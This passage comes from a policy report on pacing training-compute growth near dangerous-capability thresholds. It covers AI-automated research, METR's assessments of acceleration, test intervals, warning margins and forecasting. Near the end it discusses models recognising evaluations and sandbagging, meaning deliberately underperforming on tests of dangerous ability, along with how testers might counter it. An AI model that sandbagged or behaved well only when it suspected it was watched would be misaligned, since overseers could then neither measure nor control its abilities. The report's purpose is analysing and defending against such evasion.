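| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

The top row uses the speed-up formula again, with experiments as the half of the work that AI can't accelerate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

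Eth and Davidson accept that the need for compute would slow an explosion, but they note that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. But some evidence suggests that AI labour runs into diminishing returns quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to shorten the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

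A shortage of compute for experiments would do little to make a limit on the growth of the largest training run effective. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The limit would leave most of the other 90% unrestricted, and a company barred from training a bigger model could use the spare chips for more experiments.

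Training compute could matter in another way. Some algorithms are much better than older ones only in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until T grows, and capability stays at T². An allowance of 58% more training compute a year would then hold the growth of C to a factor of 2.5, however fast AI did research.

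This would make a growth limit much more effective if it lasted. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger. Under a long-lasting limit, they would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that do well in small runs, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that rapid self-improvement may still be possible that way. A limit might therefore work well at first and become less effective as research adapts to it.

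### How much AI contributes now

The largest figures measure output in particular tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. A recurring test measures how much a model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day as before, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

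An eightfold gain in coding can mean only a modest gain overall. If programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the speed-up formula gives a factor of 1.8. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from the code figures, in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

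Estimates of how much AI speeds up research as a whole rose during the autumn. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less sure of this because its tests no longer measured improvements well (Benzinga, 2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. On 5 November, METR published its assessment after investigating inside the company for several months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main findings that capability was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from increasing.

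If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling in pace, AI alone multiplies the pace by at least 1.5. By the speed-up formula, AI must then do at least a third of the work researchers used to do. The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026 is consistent with this but has other possible causes.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, and that much of the removed evidence allows several interpretations. The public case for acceleration rests largely on capability scores, and the acceleration is clearer when these include unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz grants that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise.

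The assessment moved Tom Davidson, co-author of the 2025 study, strongly towards expecting full automation soon and moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate after that (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). He argues that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, but that experiments could still become the bottleneck later. In the table of elasticities, research can never go more than twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, but it may go 30 times as fast with an elasticity of 2, so a laboratory that has just reached a twofold speed-up could be on either course.

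METR's broader update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer than those in METR's earlier collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

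If research needs that kind of judgement throughout, people still have to do the tasks in the speed-up formula that resist automation. But AI's judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

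A controlled experiment avoids some of the problems with surveys and code counts. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI could be larger, since the comparison was with an older model. But AI does best on tasks like this one, where the result is easy to measure, so the speed-up on other research could be smaller.

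### Fully automated coding and what comes after

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses full automation of software engineering as a milestone and calls AI that reaches it an Automated Coder. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an illustration in which development at full speed takes another year and a half to get from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The gap exists because a company with an Automated Coder still needs someone to decide which experiments are worth running.

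Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all of AI research differ by several years. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model that projected 99% automation around 2032. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. After METR's assessment in November, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year.

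These forecasts concern somewhat different events, so the dates do not show how much any one forecaster's view has changed. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, automating 90% of research speeds it up by a factor of 7, and automating 99% speeds it up by a factor of 17. A forecast of "near full automation" without a percentage therefore leaves the effect on progress uncertain by more than a factor of two. Extrapolating a trend is also least reliable for the last few tasks, which may have remained unautomated because they are unlike the others.

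In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

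The statement's signatories want the option to buy time, because competition deters any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement does not call for an immediate slowdown or name a level of compute or capability at which one should begin. The signatories also say it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress. The large number of signatures from inside the industry is good evidence that the concern is widespread there, but weak evidence about where a threshold lies. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, did compare the danger to a nuclear chain reaction that reaches a critical point.

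### Sharp threshold or gradual slope

The feedback condition has an exact critical point, as a chain reaction does, but AI research may change little when it crosses that point. With r = 0.95, each doubling takes about 4% longer than the last, and with r = 1.05, about 3% less. An outside observer would need to see many doublings to tell these apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same problem using a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The transition need not happen at any particular level of capability. It can happen before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without it.

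The speed-up from automation also begins long before AI can do everything. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and METR's own findings in the autumn suggest that this has now happened. How steeply the speed-up rises from here depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining work. Suppose that the share of research AI can do follows the S-curve used earlier for single tasks, and that AI works 20 times as fast as people:

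| Effective compute relative to the point where AI does half the work | Speed-up with a steep curve (s = 3 in the S-curve) | Speed-up with a gentle curve (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Equal | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ten times | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| One hundred times | 19 | 6.1 |

On the steep curve, one tenfold increase takes research from about twice its old speed to more than ten times, and developers were achieving a tenfold increase in less than a year even before AI helped them much. On the gentle curve, the speed-up less than doubles with each tenfold increase. The curves cross at a speed-up of about two, so we can't tell from the present speed-up which is closer to the truth. The weak results on judgement favour the gentle curve, since they suggest that some tasks won't be automated for a while. METR found no bottlenecks at Anthropic, which favours the steep curve, though Anthropic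 removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Progress may also come in spurts. If AI is good at improving only one part of training, that part soon takes up so little of the total cost that further improvement hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency and so can at most double in efficiency. Rapid progress could then stall until AI learns to improve the next part, and a regulator who saw the slowdown might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

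The present evidence fits a gradual slope that may become very steep better than it fits a single threshold. This is in some ways worse for a growth limit. In biology or cyber offence, a regulator can hope to find a range of effective compute in which one more doubling is unusually dangerous. Automated research makes algorithms improve faster, so the same doubling of training compute adds more capability each year than it did the year before, and the limit can become too loose even if nobody changes or breaks it.

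Automated research may not speed up every dangerous ability equally. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier fields. An attack on a computer network either succeeds or fails, so AI can practise it as it practises programming. Laboratory biology gives slower and less certain feedback. Automated research could therefore bring new cyber abilities forward by years while practical help with biological weapons improved much more slowly.

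## Judging in advance how near a threshold is

A regulator who wants to slow the growth of training compute before models reach a dangerous-capability threshold has to recognize that the threshold is near while models still fail at the dangerous task. AI companies have had the same problem since 2023, when they began promising to have safeguards ready before a model became dangerous. They can test models at intervals, look for rare successes, extend past trends or ask experts, but some of these methods give much more warning than others.

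### Testing after a fixed multiple of compute

One method is to test a model each time its effective compute grows by a set factor. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, including during a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after every twofold increase and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

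A lot can change between two such tests. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, that its chance of success follows the S-curve used earlier, and that effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year:

| Growth in effective compute before the next test | Time this takes | Success at the next test if s = 3 | Success at the next test if s = 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
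| Twofold | 3.3 months | 11% | 40% |
| Fourfold | 6.6 months | 24% | 89% |
| Sixfold | 8.5 months | 35% | 97% |

The value of 8.4 comes from the Zero Energy cyber range, assuming that GPT-6 Astra had only twice the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the gentler curve, testing at any of the three factors would catch the rise partway. On the steeper one, with a fourfold interval, the model could go from one success in twenty to almost nine in ten between tests. A fixed test interval therefore depends on the same equal-steps assumption as a constant growth allowance. Anthropic partly allowed for this by suggesting that higher levels of risk might call for a test after every doubling.

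All three companies have since changed their schedules. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the three-month interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests to new or updated deployments. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could bring new abilities with less training than before. A rule based on compute alone would miss some of those gains. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have gained meaningful new abilities.

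Testing before release suits a company that is deciding whether to release a model. A regulator who enforces a growth limit has to decide before a training run begins, but a release test comes after the compute has been used. The result can still inform a decision about the next run, but only if it comes with an estimate of how much closer to the threshold that run will bring the model.

### How much room a warning level needs

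A warning level is a test result that a company or regulator sets below a threshold, so that there is time to act before a model reaches the threshold itself. The necessary margin between the two is

margin = growth rate × (test interval + response time) + elicitation error.

Elicitation means finding out what a model can do at its best, with good prompts, tools and extra training. The elicitation error is how much stronger the model is than the test suggests. The formula describes the worst case, where a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, nobody notices that it has crossed that level until a full interval later, and the response takes more time.

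Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, tests run every three months, a response takes six months, and the elicitation error is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The margin is then 1 × (0.25 + 0.5) + 0.3 = 1.05 orders of magnitude, so the alarm has to go off at about 1/11 of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If growth triples, the margin becomes 3 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 2.55 orders of magnitude, and the alarm has to go off at about 1/355 of that compute.

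A margin set when progress was slower can fail completely when progress speeds up. Subtracting the elicitation error from the margin of 1.05 orders of magnitude leaves 0.75, which tripled growth uses up in three months. Tests are also three months apart, so the warning could come on the day the model reaches the threshold. Automated AI research is the most likely cause of such a speed-up, so the margins for biology and cyber offence depend partly on how close models are to the automated-research threshold.

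The buffers that companies chose in 2023 and 2024 were smaller than the example requires. Anthropic aimed for a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute it was worried about, a margin of 0.78 orders of magnitude. Its fourfold test interval could use up 0.60 of that, and the remaining 0.18 would last about two months at one order a year, with no allowance for elicitation error. Google designed its early tests so that a model would pass them before coming within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. Because it also planned to test at sixfold intervals, the worst case left no time before that level.

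Those margins make more sense if the company stops training at the alarm, because growth then falls to zero while it prepares, and it needs no extra room for its response time. Anthropic promised such a pause in 2023 if its safeguards were not ready, and Google planned either to pause work or to add further protocols. But in the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says it can't commit unilaterally to everything it recommends for the industry, since a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. If a developer might not pause, the formula has to include its response time.

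Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing was too immature to set the buffer's size with confidence. Google now uses alert thresholds, which should flag a critical level before the next assessment, and it may test more often or move the alert if progress is too fast for the buffer. This is sensible because the right margin depends on the rate of progress. However, Google may also update an alert that a model has already set off, if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. Such an update will sometimes rightly correct an oversensitive test, but the same rule could let a company continue after every alarm.

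In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues questioned 166 experts about such thresholds for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that the limits of testing make capability thresholds hard to set and check, and that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. They also thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey is two years old, but companies still have a conflict of interest when they assess their own risks.

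The formula also treats the position of the threshold as known. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then modeling how harm could occur to work out which abilities would push risk above that level. They also call current risk estimates highly unreliable. If experts disagree by an order of magnitude about where the danger begins, their disagreement is nearly as large as the entire margin of 1.05.

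### Two weeks' notice in 2026

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent test of how much warning a company gets. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's Critical level for cyber offence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model with that rating. OpenAI had gathered the early evidence in the weeks before the first report, so it had somewhat more notice than the public, but still much less than the six months in the example.

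OpenAI had expected to update its 2025 framework before any of its models reached Critical abilities. The framework says that a model with such abilities needs safeguards even during development, and that work on it should stop until the company has specified those safeguards. On the day of the August announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs. OpenAI did notice the danger before release, which counts in favour of its tests. But the model already existed by then, so a limit on training compute could no longer have affected it.

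### Looking for rare successes

A model may succeed at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts long before it is of any use to an attacker. Testers who can detect such rare successes get more notice. If the true success rate is p, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The next table adds how long it would take to reach even odds of success if effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year:

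| True success rate | Attempts needed | Time to even odds if s = 3 | Time to even odds if s = 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 17 months | 6 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 months | 9 months |

Each extra row requires ten times as many attempts and adds eight or nine months of notice on the gentle curve, but only three on the steep one. With s = 8.4, even 2,995 attempts would give only just enough notice for a three-month test interval and a six-month response, with no margin for elicitation error.

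Anthropic's first tests for autonomous abilities used far fewer attempts. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. The policy gave five example tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model with a true success rate of 10% on all five would reach the threshold with a probability of 77%. At a 5% success rate the probability is 32%, and at 2% it is only 5%. The test is reasonably good at detecting a model that succeeds one time in ten, but it would almost never detect one that succeeds one time in a hundred.

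Running thousands of attempts at a long task is expensive, though a large company could afford it for a few tasks. At Anthropic's budget of up to $1,000 per attempt, 3,000 attempts at one task would cost up to $3 million. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500,000. Laboratory biology is much harder to test this way, because nobody can recruit 3,000 novices for eight weeks to look for one success.

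Hu, Liu and colleagues developed the method in their 2023 paper *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They had small models generate answers until one passed an automatic check, then calculated the success rate from the number of attempts. Models that had seemed to fail completely were in fact improving steadily. From these results, the researchers predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would write code, and came within 0.05% of its actual score. That model was tiny compared with current frontier models. Some abilities also improved faster than the researchers' usual formula predicted, so a forecaster using that formula would expect those abilities to arrive later than they do.

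One success is not enough to predict when a model will become dangerous, because a single success in 3,000 attempts is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 120,000. The tester also has to know how steep the curve is, which takes at least two models. If one model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and another with four times the effective compute succeeds once in 100, then s is about 3.8, and reaching even odds would take another 16-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, that would take 13 months. The estimate depends on accurate compute figures, which companies would have to share with the regulator.

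For tasks with many steps, testers can measure how much help a model needs instead of waiting for a complete success. Google DeepMind (2024) described research on how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, as a possible basis for an early warning system. To estimate this, an expert can choose the best of several actions that the model suggests at each step. If the model needs the expert to pick the one good action out of eight at each of four steps, and would otherwise choose at random, its unaided chance of success is 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096. The tester then needs 32 suggestions and an expert, instead of some 12,000 unaided attempts to be fairly sure of seeing one success. But the expert may recognise a good idea that the model would never have pursued, and the estimate then puts the model closer to success than it is.

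### Training weaker models to preview stronger ones

Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on tasks where those models had done no better than chance. The more examples they used, the weaker the model in which the ability first appeared. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to predict how strong a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

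The researchers checked the method on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, that tested abilities larger public models had already acquired. For only some tasks, they could correctly predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. A factor of four is 0.60 orders of magnitude, or 6.6 months of growth at 1.1 orders a year. The worked margin is 1.05 orders, so the method would not be enough by itself.

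The method also needs many examples of the task done well. Those exist for school mathematics, but few people have recorded a complete attack on a well-defended network. A collection of successful steps towards a biological weapon would be dangerous, and a model fine-tuned on it could be too. The method therefore suits harmless tasks that need similar skills, but the forecaster then has to assume that the harmless and dangerous abilities appear at about the same time.

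### Extending a trend

Anyone with a few years of results can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a warning level. Epoch AI tested this method on its own capability index, METR's time horizon and two other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. It compared each curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the test.

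On three of the four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted better than a single straight line. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also depends partly on hindsight. In early 2024, when forecasters most needed to know that the trend was about to change, nobody could have fitted the line for reasoning models because OpenAI had not yet released the first such model.

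Missing such a change leads to large forecasting errors within a year or two. A forecaster who extended the pre-April 2024 trend in Epoch AI's index would have been 7 points too low after one year and 14 points too low after two. If ten points multiply the odds of success by nine, as in the earlier example, a task with a forecast success rate of 5% would have had an actual rate of 20% after one year and 53% after two.

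Cyber offence provides an even starker example. Going from the 16-minute tasks of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eight-hour tasks takes about 4.9 doublings. At the pace AISI estimated in November 2025, models would have reached eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028, and at its revised pace of February 2026, in August 2027. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's eight-hour tasks in April 2026. Six tasks are too few to determine a time horizon, but even the revised forecast was probably more than a year too late.

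Even with an accurate trend, a regulator has to convert it into a forecast of the dangerous ability. A regulator who had perfectly predicted the index scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would still have needed to know that success on Zero Energy would jump between those two close scores. Trends are most useful for estimating the growth rate in the margin formula, where a regulator can correct an error after a few new models, and least useful for predicting the month in which a model will cross a particular threshold.

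### Human trials and expert forecasts

A trial with real people comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it is slow. The novice trial in biology took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. At 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute grows about three and a half times in six months, so even a well-run trial describes models that companies have already replaced. For judging nearness, a trial is mainly useful for calibrating test scores. If models that scored 44% on a test gave novices little benefit in 2025, testers can ask whether newer models with the same score also give little benefit, and raise or lower the warning level accordingly.

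Experts can weigh all the evidence together, including trials, test scores and news from the laboratories. But their record on timing is poor. In the biosecurity forecasting study, most of them predicted the virology test result years later than it came.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored a broader set of AI forecasts spanning 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion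 in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI progress, yet he predicted that models would score only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

When nearly all forecasters err in the same direction, averaging more forecasts doesn't help. A regulator could add a correction, such as assuming that a threshold will arrive in half the time the median expert expects. But eighteen months of unusually fast progress is weak evidence for any particular correction, and the forecasts Todd scored concern revenue and benchmarks more than dangerous abilities. The bias may also apply only to what models can do on a computer, because forecasters overestimated how well the novices in the biology trial would do.

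### The European duty to forecast

In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to make such forecasts themselves. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers for most of the severe risks they track, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

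Whether a company gives a single date or a distribution can greatly affect a regulator's chance of responding in time. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely to cross the next tier in any of the coming 24 months, so its median date is a year away. A regulator who needs six months to respond and has only that date might wait six months before starting, which leaves a 50% chance of being too late. A regulator who sees the whole distribution knows that even starting today leaves a 25% chance of being too late.

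The duty is a good one because companies know more than outsiders about their next models. But it covers each company's own progress, while a growth limit applies to the largest run in the industry. A company that is behind may honestly report that its next tier is years away. Companies may also keep their European obligations apart from their general safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act and depends on legal compute thresholds, whereas its Preparedness Framework does not. If companies had to file dated probabilities, regulators could score them as Todd did and would learn after a few rounds whose forecasts need correcting.

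### When a test shows less than a model can do

Every method that starts from a test result fails if the model can do more than the test shows, usually because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might seem incapable of carrying them out when it is only refusing. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best tools available. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users will find better methods after release.

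Even a little extra training can change a low score considerably. In an experiment published in METR's research notes in April 2026, researchers used small sets of examples to fine-tune four reasoning models to follow instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On different tasks from those in training, the models' average success rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. On an S-curve with s = 3, that rise corresponds to about 0.39 orders of magnitude of effective compute, more than the allowance of 0.3 in the worked example. The ability is unusual, so the figure may not carry over to biology or cyber offence, but it shows that an elicitation error of this size is realistic.

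Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. On 16 November 2026, METR published a study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait. This matters most for the alignment tests, where a model could behave well only because it suspects it is being watched. For a growth limit, the worry is that a model could also recognise a test of dangerous ability and fail on purpose. A model would need to distinguish the tests to do this, but its ability to distinguish them is not evidence that it fails deliberately.

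The margin formula would fail if a model deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged. Poor prompts might hide a factor of two or three in effective compute, but there is no natural limit to how much a model could hide by failing on purpose. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging as an area for research and suggested that testers either find a way to elicit the ability despite it or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored. To elicit the ability, testers could fine-tune the model on correct answers, since a model that already has an ability should need few examples to start showing it. To set the upper bound, they could use the scores of earlier models or the trend in related abilities. A sudden drop below that trend would itself be a warning sign.

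A simpler problem is that tests saturate. Once a model solves everything in a test, as Mythos Preview did with AISI's longest tasks, its score no longer shows how capable it is, and testers can't estimate how fast it is improving. In November 2026 METR wrote that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Harder tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models were soon finishing it every time. When new tests take about as long to build as models take to beat them, the test interval in the formula becomes the time needed to build the next test.

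Other tests exaggerate ability. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A regulator who based a warning level on that score would raise the alarm too early. An early alarm does less harm than a missed threshold, but several in a row would make companies and governments less willing to act on the next one.

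### Recognising the AI research threshold

For automated AI research, companies rely heavily on signs that appear only once progress has begun to accelerate. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the threshold is reached if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year would grow 81-fold.

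METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 shows how hard it is to apply the second condition. Taken at face value, the central estimate of a twofold speed-up equals the threshold, and the range extends well above and below it. Whether the threshold has been met also depends on the baseline. Anthropic uses the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to research, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic revised its definition twice in 2026 and concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms.

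OpenAI distinguishes between an early and a late sign of full automation. The early one is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late one is making improvements as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. By the time the late sign is confirmed, effective compute may have grown by more than the entire margin in the worked example. If it normally grows by one order of magnitude a year, three months at five times that pace multiply it by 18.

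OpenAI also has a lower level that could serve as a warning. A model reaches it when it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Companies can measure this with experiments on their own staff, well before AI does all the research. Google likewise plans to use evidence about its own pace of work, because hardly anyone will put more effort into using AI for AI research than a leading AI company. Attackers, by contrast, may work harder than the developer to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The elicitation error should therefore be smaller for this threshold than for the other two, as long as the company shares what it finds.

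## How much a limit should tighten near a threshold

Even if everyone agreed that the next tenfold increase in training compute was 50 times as dangerous as the last, that alone would not be a reason to go through it slowly. If the danger comes only from crossing a certain level, crossing it slowly just delays both the danger and the benefits of better AI, so the choice is whether to cross it at all.

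Economists reached this result in work on natural resources. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, discuss cases such as pumping groundwater near a coast, where seawater enters once the water falls below some unknown level. The danger exists only while the water is sinking to new lows. A manager who holds it steady takes no risk. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, restate the result for a quantity that becomes dangerous as it rises, which fits training compute better. If harm follows a crossing at once, the chance of survival depends only on the highest level reached. Going further is worthwhile as long as

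gain from a small further increase > chance that the threshold lies in it × damage.

Growth should stop where the expected harm of another doubling equals its benefit. If one more doubling is worth 1 unit and reaching the threshold would do 50 units of harm, developers should continue only while the chance of reaching it in that doubling is below 2%. This rule doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, so the case for a tighter limit on the growth rate near a threshold also needs the premise that taking more time over a step makes it safer.

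### Why time might lower the risk

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives the basic argument in an essay on restraining AI capabilities. Safety research takes time, and developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next won't be catastrophic. AI may end up doing most of that research, but it will need time too.

Slower growth reduces risk more directly in cyber offence than in biology. If defenders follow attackers by a fixed time, slower growth shrinks the attackers' lead in capability. In biology, the extra years help only if someone uses them, for instance to pass a law on DNA screening.

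In a simple model where extra time does reduce risk, compute grows in tenfold steps. Each step has a risk of r × speed, or r/t if it takes t years, where r can differ between steps. Adding a little time to a step lowers its risk at a rate of r/t² per year. If the total time for all the steps is fixed, total risk is lowest when this rate is the same in every step. Otherwise, moving some time from one step to another would lower the total. The best time for a step is therefore proportional to √r, and the best speed to 1/√r.

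Take four steps with r = 1, 1, 9 and 1, and 12 years to get through them:

| Years spent on each step | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (constant allowance) | 4.0 |
| 2, 2, 6, 2 (best division) | 3.0 |
| 2, 6, 2, 2 (slow in the wrong step) | 5.7 |
| 1, 1, 9, 1 (time in proportion to r) | 4.0 |

The units of risk are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. The best division of time removes a quarter of the risk without taking any longer. Slowing down one step too early is considerably worse than the constant rule, because it takes time away from the step where it was needed.

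The last row shows that a regulator who makes a step last nine times as long when it is nine times as dangerous does no better than one who ignores the difference, because this leaves too little time for the other steps. The same is true for any values of r. In this model, a regulator who can't tell how much more dangerous a step is should prefer a moderate slowdown to a fully proportional one.

### From the model to a growth allowance

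If training compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, four tenfold steps take 20 years. With the same values of r, total risk over those 20 years is lowest when the limit is 0.3 orders a year in the safer steps and 0.1 in the dangerous one. The largest training run could then double every year in the safer steps but grow by only 26% a year in the dangerous one. Total risk would fall from 2.4 to 1.8.

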